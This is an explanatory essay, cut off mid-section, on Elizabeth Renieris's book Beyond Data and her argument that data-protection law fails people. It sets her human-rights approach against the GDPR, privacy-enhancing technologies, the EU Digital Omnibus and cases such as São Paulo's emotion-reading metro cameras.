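# Elizabeth Renieris on data, human rights and the regulation of AI

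## Who is Elizabeth Renieris, and what led to the book?

Elizabeth M. Renieris is a data-protection and privacy lawyer who writes about how governments should regulate digital technology, including AI. She has co-written *MIT Sloan Management Review*'s yearly expert panels on responsible AI, meaning the policies and checks organisations use to try to avoid harm from the AI they build or use. In *Beyond Data* (MIT Press, 2023), she argues that half a century of law about data has failed to protect people. The book grew out of essays, talks and testimony from 2019 to 2022 about the sale of personal data, COVID-19 certificates, digital identity and the blockchain-based internet that its promoters call Web3.

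Renieris has been a senior research associate at the Institute for Ethics in AI, a centre within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, since October 2021. The institute opened in February 2021 to bring philosophers and other humanities scholars together with people who build and use AI. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's announcement of 28 October 2021, *Elizabeth M. Renieris appointed Senior Research Associate at the Oxford Institute*, gave her subject as the ethics of digital identity systems that use AI. "Senior research associate" is the middle of three titles on the institute's *Research Associates* page, which does not define them. It seems to be an affiliation that people can hold alongside a main job, since Renieris was running a laboratory at Notre Dame when the institute appointed her, and Daniel Susskind, whom it appointed at the same time, was at King's College London. The institute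 still listed her in January 2026, and SXSW London's speaker profile, *Elizabeth Renieris*, gave the same title in May.

Renieris's earlier jobs explain much of what she later wrote. Renieris (2021) recalled in *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives Committee on Financial Services* that she began as a lawyer on cybersecurity policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, and later learned that the breach of the government's personnel office had exposed her records along with those of more than 22 million other Americans. She then practised data-protection law on three continents, mostly for financial technology, and founded a consultancy, HACKYLAWYER, whose clients included the World Bank and the European Commission. By 2021 she was founding director of the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab and held fellowships at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and Stanford's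 Digital Civil Society Lab. She had also worked in the digital identity industry, whose products she attacks. According to CoinDesk's *Resignation at Identity Initiative Raises Doubts About Immunity Passes*, she had been in-house counsel at two digital identity startups.

### The vocabulary of data protection

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name on a delivery list or a phone's location history. Data-protection laws, which legislatures began to pass in the 1970s, set conditions for collecting, using and sharing such data. Many rely on notice and consent, which means an organisation tells people how it will use their data and asks them to agree, usually with a privacy policy and a button. They also grant data subject rights, which let people see, correct, delete or move the data others hold about them. The EU's General Data Protection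 Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, has all these features, and countries around the world have copied it. The GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more data than they need for their purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary (storage limitation).

The right to privacy is older and broader than data protection. In *Beyond Data*, Renieris traces it to national constitutions and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which protect a person's home, family and correspondence against interference, primarily by the state. Data protection derives from that right, but lawmakers devised it in response to computers, and it covers only the handling of data. Either can be violated without the other. An official who searches a house without cause violates the owner's privacy even if he writes nothing down, while a shop that leaves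 its customer list unsecured may breach data-protection law without disturbing anyone's private life. In much of her early writing, Renieris complains that people mistake data protection for the broader right to privacy.

### Against owning data

In the late 2010s, a popular remedy for the power of technology companies was to make personal data the property of the person it describes, who could then charge for it. The musician will.i.am had argued for this in *The Economist*. In *Legal Frameworks for Humanity in the Digital Age*, a short paper for a workshop on digital identity, Renieris (2019) began by trying to explain the idea's appeal. All digital data consists of the same bits and moves easily from hand to hand, so it feels like money. But data always represents something else, such as a payment, a remark or a heartbeat, and its meaning and the law that should govern it depend on what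 it represents. Calling all data property ignores that context.

Her example is the convergence of money and speech. Financial law exists to restrict and control, whereas speech law presumes freedom. Once payments and conversations both become streams of data, a regulator who treats a digital payment purely as money may censor people, because some payments, such as a donation to a protest movement, can also be expressive. Treating digital speech purely as speech may damage people's power to buy and bargain. Renieris instead proposed treating personal data as an extension of a person's identity and attaching inalienable rights to it, which nobody can sell.

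In *You Really Don't Want to Sell Your Data* (2020), written for *Slate* with Ravi Naik and Jonnie Penn, she added an argument about power, warning that without such rights, ownership would erode the control of the people who need it most. At a conference panel that summer she called individual ownership a divide-and-conquer strategy, because a person haggling alone with a very large company has almost no leverage. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ownership or rights* (2020), an account of that panel, also records the opposing case. Brittany Kaiser, who campaigns for data ownership, compared it to renting out a flat, with terms agreed in advance and damages if the tenant breaks them, and argued that the income could feed families. Kaiser put the income from Facebook data at $17 per person per quarter, or about 19 cents a day. That would matter to someone living on less than two dollars a day,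 but it would not feed a family, even if other companies paid something as well. Another panellist, Daniel Mwesigwa, put the average revenue per user in Uganda at $7.

On the question of price, Renieris replied that recognising a thing's value does not commit anyone to selling it, and gave clean air and water as examples. This is more persuasive than her other claim on the panel, that personal data is too bound up with the person to be transferred at all. Companies transfer it every day, and according to the panel, Cambridge Analytica paid about 75 cents for each US voter profile. She needs the moral claim that the law should not allow such sales.

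Legal scholars have since argued both for and against data ownership. Ignacio Cofone, in *Beyond data ownership*, reaches Renieris's conclusion with a more economic argument. He argues that ownership proposals in practice transfer rights by consent alone, so they have the known faults of consent. The buyer knows more than the seller and has more bargaining power, and the sale does not cover what the buyer later infers. The proposals also create moral hazard, since a company that has paid for data has little reason to limit the harm it does with it. Jurcys, Donewald and colleagues, in *Ownership of User-Held Data*, defend property rights in the data that people gather from different sources and keep in their own personal store. This proposal is narrower than the one Renieris attacked, and it does not settle what happens to the copies that companies hold.

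Renieris's position changed between 2019 and 2020. In 2019 she wanted inalienable rights *in* data. On the 2020 panel she quoted the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, "If we begin with the data, we've already lost", and asked instead what rights people have apart from anything that happens to their data. In the book she keeps this later position instead of the earlier one, and predicts that as data comes to permeate everything, there will be no such thing as data rights, "only rights".

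### Against leaving it to the individual

In *The future of data governance* (April 2020), Renieris criticized personal data stores, which let each person lock up their own data, as "hyper-individualistic". She complained that even leading thinkers on digital infrastructure had nothing better to propose.

That June, she explained what she wanted instead in the *Moral Data Markets* episode of a Stanford Law School podcast. People who walk into a building rely on others to have checked that it is structurally sound and that the owner has the right permits. Digital systems, she said, are now "the built environment" too, and nobody should have to vet every second of their digital life for danger.

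An essay she wrote the same year for the Me2B Alliance, which Internet Safety Labs (2021) later published, comes closest to describing what the building code would contain. The code would ban some practices and regulate other products according to their risk. By default, a company could collect only the data its service needs, and one that wanted more would take on heavier duties. She reasons that someone who installs an app has a relationship with its maker and agrees to that company's terms, but the app also brings in many intermediaries whose businesses depend on the data it generates. The user never deals with these intermediaries, and in her account the law covers only the relationship between the user and the app's maker.

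The Bennett School of Public Policy (2022) at Cambridge has explained a further reason to doubt individual control more clearly than Renieris did. Lenders once judged applicants on their own records. Now they can also use the records of similar people to predict how an applicant will behave, so someone who guards their own data carefully is still affected by what others have shared.

The comparison with buildings has a weakness. Engineers broadly agree on what it means for a building to fail, so a code can set rules to prevent it. People do not agree as broadly on whether targeted advertising, for example, is a failure or a service, and an inspector cannot settle that question. The book takes up the comparison almost word for word, describing a world in which data "constitutes the built environment", and turns to human rights for the standard that the comparison lacked.

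### Immunity passports

In the spring of 2020, companies and governments were considering certificates that would let people who had recovered from COVID-19 travel or go back to work. Some designs used a blockchain, a record that many computers hold in identical copies and that nobody can alter afterwards. In May, Renieris, Sherri Bucher and Christian Smith warned in *The Dangers of Blockchain-Enabled "Immunity Passports" for COVID-19* (2020) that such certificates could interfere with privacy, free movement, work and education even if they were voluntary.

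Ledger Insights' *Advisor resigns from ID2020 objecting to blockchain immunity passports for COVID-19* summarizes the argument against the passports. Human rights law permits a government to restrict a right only if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary for a particular aim and is proportionate to it. The three writers knew of no legal framework that made clear how the data behind these credentials would be governed. The medical case was weak because antibody tests were unreliable and nobody knew whether antibodies gave immunity or how long it would last. If jobs depended on a certificate, some people might infect themselves on purpose to get one. The technology was also immature. The credentials needed an internet connection, and some versions did not require a check that the person presenting a credential was the person it described.

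Renieris also resigned from the technical advisory committee of ID2020, an alliance of companies and charities that promotes digital identity for people who have none, and whose director had written a paper on immunity certificates. In her resignation email, reported by CoinDesk, she cited the alliance's opacity, corporate influence and "techno-solutionism", or treating a social problem as a technical one. ID2020 replied that it shared her commitment to human rights and that certificates without safeguards would do more harm than good. The remaining disagreement was over whether anyone should build certificates at all. Ledger Insights made the best point against her, that she had not considered the alternative. Several projects then under way ignored the technical standards she criticised, and if certificates were coming anyway, those projects might turn out worse.

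The medical part of the argument soon became outdated because vaccines changed what a certificate could prove. By April 2021, Renieris was making a different argument. *What's Really at Stake with Vaccine Passports* (2021) treats the passports as an example of how the pandemic sped up the building of digital identity systems, rather than as a temporary health measure. This objection does not depend on how well any test or vaccine works.

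### Testimony to Congress

Renieris took it to Congress three months later, testifying on 16 July 2021 at a virtual hearing of the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The hearing was about how to verify identity online while preserving privacy. In *Tech Ethics Lab director testifies before House Financial Services Committee*, Roddel counts her as one of five expert witnesses.

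Renieris told the task force that digital identity was becoming critical infrastructure, like power grids, and that the federal government should lead in setting standards for it, including standards for the AI and blockchain inside it. She did not oppose digital identity, but she asked for a public option alongside the commercial ones and for safeguards against surveillance. Her most distinctive request was for rules on when anyone may demand identification. In physical life people seldom have to show a document. Renieris argued that if checking identity becomes cheap and effortless, businesses will routinely ask for it where they never did before. Pricing could also encourage more checks, because a vendor that charges per verification earns more with each one. She described this as a risk and named no company whose pricing had had that effect.

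In the testimony, Renieris disagreed with engineers about what "privacy" means. Their favourite example is a credential that proves its holder is over 21 without revealing a date of birth. She called this secrecy, a mathematical exercise in withholding data points, and said it leaves out the purpose of privacy, which is to protect a person's autonomy and to protect them from interference and discrimination. She had made a related point that April about privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let organisations use data while limiting what they reveal about individuals. In *Why PETs (privacy-enhancing technologies) may not always be our friends* (2021), she wrote that overreliance on them risked making privacy "the handmaiden of surveillance". She added in the testimony that organisations feel freer to require a check when it looks harmless.

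She also had two specific complaints about the technology. Software that matches a selfie to a passport photograph learns from millions of faces, but people debating its users' privacy tend to forget those whose faces trained it. Blockchains copy data to every computer in the network and keep it indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with the principles of data minimisation and storage limitation.

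Much of *Beyond Data* already appears in the testimony, which cites the book under a working title, *A Future Beyond Data*, and makes its central claim that a system can keep its data private and secure and still fail to protect the people it affects. Her example is a phone that never sends its data anywhere but runs an algorithm that manipulates its owner. The "handmaiden" idea also recurs in the book's criticism that privacy now serves the companies it ought to restrain.

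### Web3 and the neglect of repair

Around 2021, investors and developers gave the name Web3 to a third generation of the internet, built on blockchains, that was supposed to take power away from the large platforms. Its defenders told critics to build something better or keep quiet. In *Amid the Hype over Web3, Informed Skepticism Is Critical*, Renieris (2022) rejected that demand. She adapted the term "planned obsolescence", the practice of designing products to need replacing, and coined "imaginative obsolescence" for the same thing happening to visions of the future. Each new vision draws money and attention away from fixing the systems people already use and makes regulators start again, which she suggested was perhaps "exactly the point".

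Her evidence was that Web3 was already reproducing the old problems. OpenSea, a leading marketplace for digital collectibles, was struggling with racist content and copyright theft. Women reported groping and harassment in virtual worlds. When Kazakhstan shut down its internet, the shutdown also disrupted cryptocurrency mining there, which was supposedly beyond any government's reach. These are anecdotes from a young industry, as she partly conceded, but they count against the claim that decentralised technology would be immune to such problems.

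Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, replied that people had been trying to fix the existing web for years, and that a web controlled by Amazon, Facebook and Google probably cannot be fixed. He blamed the economic system, not Web3, for the danger that Web3 would turn every interaction into a sale. Renieris would accept some of this, since her essay blames decades of economic policy for concentrated power. But they differ on whether a new technical design could help before the politics changes, and she thought such attempts "bound to fail". In the book she extends this distrust to laws written around particular technologies, and urges lawmakers to stop writing them because the companies that control a technology will end up shaping its rules.

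## Why does Beyond Data say that data protection fails people?

The first chapter of *Beyond Data* opens by complaining that, after half a century of protecting data, "we have largely forgotten to protect people". In a 2023 podcast interview, Singularity's *How Data Distracts Us From Human Rights*, Renieris traced the idea to her student days. A college classmate, Mark Zuckerberg, had copied photographs of women from the websites of student residences and invited visitors to rate them against each other. The indignity stayed with her, and when she became a privacy lawyer she found that the way her field discussed such harms did not capture it. The book explains how the law came to miss harms like this one.

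1. The right to privacy in the Universal Declaration of 1948 protected the person. In her summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Renieris links this to the two world wars, when censuses, national registers and conscription became commonplace, and to the Nazis' atrocities. Privacy was supposed to keep a space around each person in which they could use their other freedoms.

2. In the 1970s and 1980s, European legislatures responded to government databases with a narrower idea, the protection of data. Anna Su, in *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, a 2023 review of the book, sets beside this a definition from Frits Hondius's 1975 monograph on the new laws. Hondius wrote that data protection safeguards the rights, freedoms and interests of the people whose data computers hold, and also guards the stored information against loss, alteration and disclosure.

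3. These laws assume that a known organisation collects data, keeps it in a separate database and uses it for a fixed purpose. Renieris argues that people now live in a "cyberphysical" world, with sensors, networks and AI built into their physical surroundings. A neighbour's doorbell camera, for instance, films passers-by who have never seen its maker's privacy policy. Su quotes the book's verdict that rules such as the GDPR rest on "an obsolete view of the digital world".

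4. Notice, consent and data subject rights therefore give people little control. According to Su, the book argues that people are now less aware of who is gathering data or drawing inferences about them. In the interview, Renieris called individual control "a complete fantasy" and admitted that she struggles to keep her own privacy settings right.

5. Companies can then redefine privacy as keeping data confidential and secure. In Renieris's summary, a company that does this faces "virtually no limits" on what else it may do. It also has a reason to bring more activity into its own systems, where it can keep rivals out in the name of privacy. Su reports that the book calls these closed systems "walled gardens".

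Renieris's interview is less reliable on the history than Su's account of the book. In the interview, Renieris said that data-protection laws spread as computers entered people's homes. But the German state of Hesse passed the first such law in 1970 and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, several years before home computers sold in significant numbers. Su's account refers instead to government databases, which fit these dates. They also fit the book's argument better, because legislators thinking of a state registry could reasonably assume that data had a known collector and a fixed purpose.

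### How privacy-enhancing technologies work

The claim that companies can redefine privacy depends on what privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) protect. Katharine Jarmul's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2023), an introduction for software developers, describes several PETs as ready for use, with rigorous guarantees. These guarantees concern what other people can learn about an individual from the data.

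Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever missed a loan payment. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again, saying yes for heads and no for tails. Any yes could be due to the coin, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who have missed a payment. If the true share is *p*, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4, so 40% yes answers imply that about 30% have missed a payment.

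Formally, a procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record and any set of results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means stronger protection. In the survey, someone who has missed a payment says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. This protects each person's answer, but it does not restrict what anyone does with the total. If the survey covered tenants, a lender could use the result to charge every tenant more, including those who never took part.

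On-device learning keeps data on the device where it was created. A phone's keyboard can learn its owner's habits without sending the messages anywhere. In a common version, federated learning, many phones train copies of one model and send only their adjustments to the company, which averages them. The company never sees the messages, but it still gets the improved model and decides how to use it.

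To make synthetic data, a program estimates the patterns in real records, such as how income varies with age and rent, then generates records of invented people that follow the same patterns. The Royal Society (2022) presented this as a way to use data without sharing it. How well it protects people depends on the program, because one that fits the real records too closely can reproduce an unusual person's record. Renieris objects that companies can use even good synthetic data in ways the law would forbid for personal data.

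She does not reject PETs altogether. She and Jules Polonetsky had earlier written a white paper for the Future of Privacy Forum on ten privacy risks and ten PETs to watch. Even when she warned against relying on them too much, in a 2021 piece for the Ada Lovelace Institute that the Berkman Klein Center excerpted, she granted that they can reduce some of the risks in legitimate uses of data. She objects that lawmakers and companies treat that as enough.

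### A lender that follows the rules

A company could obey data-protection law and still harm people. Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 past customers. It has a lawful basis for turning them into synthetic records of invented customers, checks that nobody can trace an invented customer back to a real one, and trains a model on the synthetic records. The model predicts that borrowers in certain postcodes rarely compare prices in the week before payday. That week, the lender delivers leaflets for its most expensive loan to every home in those postcodes, and it advertises its cheapest loan only in other postcodes.

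The lender has kept its customers' records confidential and made no decision about any named person. But it has taken advantage of people when they were least likely to shop around and steered whole neighbourhoods away from a better loan. Many of the people affected never gave the lender any data.

The GDPR applies to parts of this scheme. Making synthetic records from real ones uses personal data, so the lender needs a legal basis for it. If the lender used the model to score named applicants, the GDPR would cover the scoring too. It does not cover training on data that is truly anonymous, or decisions about places and groups. This leaves a gap, though a narrower one than Renieris suggests when she calls laws centred on data "easy to circumvent". Discrimination law might also apply if the postcodes closely matched ethnicity.

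Other researchers worry about the same gap. *You Still See Me* (2024) argues that companies can design privacy-preserving AI around the exemptions in data law and use it to extend surveillance. In a piece for the Open Data Institute, one of its research fellows asked what else would be at stake if technology could guarantee privacy, since data-protection law does not apply to anonymised data.

### Apple's photo scanning and Google's advertising

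*Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this part of the argument. Maria Helen Murphy teaches law at Maynooth University, and Kris Shrishak works for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They argue that privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) treat privacy as a property of data, when it is a right that people hold. Engineers usually design a PET against a list of possible attackers, and the list often leaves out the platform that runs the system and the governments that could pressure that platform.

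Their first case is NeuralHash, which Apple proposed in 2021 to detect images of child sexual abuse. The user's device would have turned each photograph into a short identifier for comparison with identifiers of known abuse images. Many cloud storage companies instead scan photographs on their servers, as Apple could have done. The system met Apple's specification for privacy, but critics said that it could flag innocent photographs, that attackers could fool it, and that a government could use it to target political opponents. Apple paused the plan and then dropped it. In 2023, its director of user privacy said that Apple could not have implemented the system without endangering users' security and privacy.

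The second case is Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of replacements for the third-party cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites. One of these, Topics, used the Chrome browser to work out a person's interests from their recent browsing so that advertisers could target them. This reduced the need for cookies, but Google's system still observed people and predicted their behaviour. Murphy and Shrishak think it is reasonable to call this "privacy washing", and add that the design would have increased Google's information advantage. Google has since retired Topics and several related tools because too few advertising companies adopted them.

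Both cases support Renieris's claim that a company can satisfy a technical definition of privacy and keep the power to watch or influence people. They are weaker evidence that companies use privacy to strengthen closed ecosystems. Only Google's plan would clearly have strengthened one, and it failed. Apple gave way to critics who meant something much broader by privacy than confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with Renieris's remark in the interview that privacy has "been gutted". Murphy and Shrishak's better evidence on market power is the cost of modern PETs, because only the few large companies that control the operating systems, browsers and app stores can realistically run them at scale.

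None of the report's 49 notes cites Renieris. Murphy and Shrishak rely on older work, including Felix Stalder's 2002 article on the failure of PETs and a 2010 critique by Seda Gürses and Bettina Berendt of treating privacy as confidentiality. Murphy and Shrishak therefore reached much the same view as Renieris from other sources, but this part of her diagnosis was not new in 2023. They still want engineers to build PETs, as part of a wider framework based on rights.

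### In defence of the GDPR

A defender of the GDPR can point out that it already does much of what Renieris asks. Article 1(2) states that the regulation protects people's fundamental rights and freedoms, in particular their right to the protection of personal data. This is close to the first half of Hondius's definition. Article 5 sets out seven principles, only one of which concerns security and confidentiality. The others include fairness and purpose limitation, which bars a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. These other principles apply even if the data never leaves the company's servers. Article 35 requires organisations to assess in advance any use of data likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

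Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German agency's credit score is itself such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. That ruling would make it harder for the invented lender to score named applicants.

On this view, enforcement is mostly at fault. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, campaigners complained about the legal basis for personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Ireland's regulator did not announce its decision until January 2023, when it fined Meta €390 million. The delay was bad, but the decision was about how Meta used people's data, and Meta could not have avoided the fine by storing the data more securely.

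In the Singularity interview, Renieris blamed the GDPR's shortcomings particularly on the "technocratic" way people had interpreted and implemented it. She also said that its drafters had not anticipated generative AI and that the law protected nobody from it. But weeks after Beyond Data appeared, Italy's data-protection authority used the GDPR to order a halt to ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month.

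Data subject rights, which Renieris calls "theoretical", have had some practical use. In netzpolitik.org's coverage of the *Digitaler Omnibus*, Muna Turki describes Uber drivers using GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers. The drivers used their data as evidence in a dispute with an employer, which fits Renieris's view that people cannot protect themselves simply by managing their own data, but the example counts against dismissing the rights altogether.

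Better enforcement would fix much of what Renieris complains about, but it would not help the people in the lender's postcodes, because the lender broke no data-protection rule. Murphy and Shrishak make the same point about decisions based on group profiles, which can harm many people without an identifiable intrusion on any one of them.

### Purtova's and Solove's alternatives

Other scholars also doubt that the law should depend on what kind of data a company holds, but for different reasons. In *The law of everything* (2018), the Netherlands-based legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued that the definition of personal data is so broad that almost any information could soon meet it. Even a weather reading could count as personal data if a city used it to predict and influence how people behave on a street. The GDPR's demanding rules would then apply everywhere and become impossible to maintain.

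Purtova thinks the category of personal data is becoming too large, whereas Renieris thinks companies can avoid it. Both can be right, because sensors turn more of daily life into personal data while companies can train models on synthetic records that data protection law doesn't cover. Purtova proposed dropping the distinction between personal and other data, having all data processing trigger some protection, and working out how to scale that protection.

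The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), criticised the stricter rules that many laws, including the GDPR, set for "sensitive" data such as health or religion. Algorithms can infer these facts from ordinary data such as shopping records, so the category has no fixed boundary. He argued that the law should focus on how organisations use data and the harm or risk that results. This would address the lender more directly than a test of whether its training records describe real people. It would also demand more of regulators, who would have to decide which kinds of persuasion count as harm. Solove wants to reform privacy law itself, whereas Renieris would start from the whole body of human rights.

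### The fight over the definition of personal data

The definition has become a political question in the EU. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposed GDPR changes are meant to boost innovation and make compliance easier while keeping the law's core intact.

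One proposal concerned pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name and someone keeps the key separately. Suppose a hospital sends coded records to an analytics company and keeps the key. The hospital can identify the patients, but the company may not be able to. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Commission wanted data to count as personal only if the organisation holding it could identify someone by means it was likely to use. If the analytics company could not identify the patients, the records would not be personal data for that company.

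According to the IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, the Commission said it was taking account of a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice on pseudonymised data. In February 2026, the EU's data-protection regulators, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), argued that the change did not match the court's case law and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". They also feared that companies would look for loopholes. CIPL, a think tank with industry backing, defends the Commission's approach in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026). It argues that too broad a definition of personal data makes companies spend their limited compliance budgets on risks that matter little.

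The governments of the member states sided with the regulators on the definition. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the GDPR's definition, as Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the position also adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone counts as identifiable, so the scope of the law could still shift.

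The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Júlia Tar (2026), in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, reported in June that a draft from its civil liberties committee would delete several of the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR. Tomas Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects a position in February 2027, after which the Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text. Until they adopt one, the current definition remains law.

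The dispute partly supports Renieris. If legislators can remove people's protection by changing a test of who can identify whom, that protection depends on a technical point that has little to do with how a company treats people. But regulators and civil society groups would have had less reason to resist narrowing the GDPR if it did as little for people as she suggests.

The Council's position also shows that a definition settles little about how data may be used. Under the Council's text, the same data would stay within the GDPR, but companies would find it easier to train AI on it. Rudl reports that they could train on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, although people could object. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has warned of a similar loosening elsewhere in the Omnibus, where a wider definition of scientific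 research could blur the line between public-interest research and commercial product development.

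## Would a human rights approach work better?

The dispute over the GDPR is about which data the law should cover. Renieris would first ask what a technology does to people, then judge those effects against all the rights in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties that followed it.

In her interview with Singularity, Renieris complained that debates about technology consider only two of more than 30 human rights, privacy and free expression. She thinks they almost always leave out economic, social and cultural rights, such as the right to benefit from scientific progress, which covers access to a vaccine. She would also revive freedom of thought, which she says people have taken for granted because until recently almost nothing could interfere with it.

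Su reads the book as also arguing for new human rights. Renieris was more cautious in the interview. She accepted that new technologies may sometimes require new laws or new readings of old rights, but she wanted governments to use existing rights before adding any. She rejects a separate class of digital rights, and she dislikes the phrase "online harms" for the same reason, since harassing someone through a phone is harassment. The proposal also includes limits on datafication, the turning of human life into data that machines can process. *Product Safety as a Human Right* (LeVasseur, 2023) quotes the book on things that "cannot or should not be turned into data at all".

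In her summary of the book, Renieris gives three reasons for starting from human rights. People have these rights because they are human, so they keep them even when a company has no data about them. The rights do not depend on a particular technology, so legislators need not start again with each invention. Finally, the companies that control data did not define these rights.

That last reason holds for the Declaration but not for the rules built on it. Renieris describes the law as layered, with human rights and constitutions at the base, then legislation, then detailed rules that change with the technology. A right to privacy does not specify how many days a shop may keep a recording. Someone has to write that rule, and companies can lobby over it just as they lobby over the GDPR.

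### A camera that reads shoppers' faces

In *Is the Metaverse a Global Panopticon*, an extract from the book, Renieris (2023) lists emotion recognition among technologies that reach "a layer deeper into our personal space", and objects that existing laws often apply only to identifiable people.

Suppose a clothes shop puts a camera above an advertising screen. Software finds each face, estimates whether the shopper looks pleased, bored or irritated, and picks the next advertisement to suit. It deletes every image within a second and never connects a face to a name.

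The GDPR probably applies to the shop's camera. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), exempts a camera only if nobody could identify a person from what it collects, as with a parking camera that avoids number plates and passers-by. The shop's camera captures recognisable faces, if only briefly. France's regulator, the CNIL, took the same view in a draft of January 2022. According to the IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*, the regulator reasoned that the GDPR covers all processing of personal data, including anonymising it.

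The shop therefore needs a legal basis. The most likely is "legitimate interest", which requires a real need that the shop could not reasonably meet by less intrusive means. It fails if the shoppers' rights outweigh the shop's interest. The shop must also tell people what the camera does and will probably have to assess the risks in advance. Under the EDPB's guidelines, if a shopper objects, the shop should stop filming that person at once unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This is hard to do with a camera that films whoever walks past. The CNIL thought it excessive to make people opt out with a gesture or special clothing. It concluded that legitimate interest could not justify choosing advertisements by people's emotions, and it could find no other legal basis for doing so.

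The answer changes if the shop only counts reactions. Under the CNIL's draft, a shop could deny people the right to opt out if doing so was necessary for reliable statistics, the results were anonymous totals, and it did not use them to make decisions about the people it had filmed. For example, it could learn that shoppers looked bored and redesign the display for later shoppers.

The GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data also don't apply to the shop, because they apply only when the purpose is to identify a particular person. The EDPB says those rules don't cover an almost identical case, in which a shop sorts customers by age and gender to choose advertisements. If the system recognised the same shopper at a second screen, the stricter rules would apply, and the shop would usually need explicit consent.

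The first step in a human rights analysis is to identify the people in front of the camera, who include children and the staff who pass it all day. The next is to identify which of their rights are at stake. These include privacy, freedom from discrimination and, for the staff, fair working conditions. Discrimination is a concern because the EDPB warns that facial analysis software performs differently by age, gender and ethnicity. The final step is to apply the test of lawfulness, necessity and proportionality that Renieris applied to immunity passports. The camera would probably fail on necessity, because the shop could learn much of what it wants from its sales figures or by asking customers.

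Both approaches would probably stop the camera for similar reasons, because the GDPR's test already includes necessity and people's rights. Data-protection regulators sometimes give more weight to rights than Renieris suggests. Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025) quotes the CNIL's opinion that age-estimation devices "inherently present risks to the fundamental rights and freedoms of individuals", even if they process images locally and delete them quickly.

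The human rights analysis is less clear about whether a shop may use a camera to read smiles. Human rights law treats the inner part of freedom of thought as absolute, so no benefit can justify intruding on it. If reading a smile counts as reading a thought, the camera is unlawful whatever its purpose, but if a smile is only visible behaviour, the shop may try to justify watching it. Alegre (2022), in *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum*, writes that emotion recognition blurs the line between people's inner and outer worlds. That explains why the right has become relevant, but a blurred line is a poor basis for an absolute ban. The GDPR also has regulators who can investigate the shop and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while a list of rights has no regulators or fines until a legislature creates them.

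Renieris's approach has more to offer where the GDPR doesn't apply. A sensor that judged a crowd's mood from its noise, and could not identify anyone even for a moment, would fall outside the GDPR, but a shop could still use it to manipulate people. Her extract describes a related danger in headsets and glasses that alter what their wearers see. People standing in the same place might see different versions of it depending on their race, gender or ability to pay, and a wearer would suffer that discrimination whether or not the company knew their name.

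### The São Paulo metro case

A Brazilian court has decided a case very similar to the shop's. ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo, installed advertising panels with cameras in seven stations. The cameras estimated passengers' age, gender and emotional reactions to the advertisements. The consumer organisation Idec sued, and ViaQuatro replied that the system detected faces without recognising them, stored no images and produced only statistics.

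A first-instance judge of the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021) ruled against the company. She wrote that merely detecting a face seemed to fall within Brazil's legal concept of biometric data, which the country's data-protection law treats as sensitive. She also relied on constitutional rights to privacy, honour and one's own image, on the special protection of children, and on consumer law, because nobody had told the passengers. Idec (2023) reports that a higher court raised the damages from R$100,000 to R$500,000 in May 2023 and that a further appeal was still possible.

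The judgment supports Renieris's claim that courts can apply existing rights to a system that doesn't identify anyone. But the judge also relied heavily on data-protection law, and read "biometric" more broadly than the EDPB does. Her order allowed ViaQuatro to resume using the panels if it informed passengers and obtained their consent, the remedy Renieris trusts least.

### Anna Su's objections

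Su praises the book for recovering a neglected history of privacy law and for showing clearly where current regulation falls short. She concludes from that history that technology companies and their products are not inevitable. However, she has doubts about the remedy the book proposes.

She finds the book "light on details on what that might look like in practice". Few people dispute that human rights treaties apply to AI, just as contract, tort and competition law do, so the task is to show how they apply. She points to a report by Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, which systematically described the digital technologies that welfare states use.

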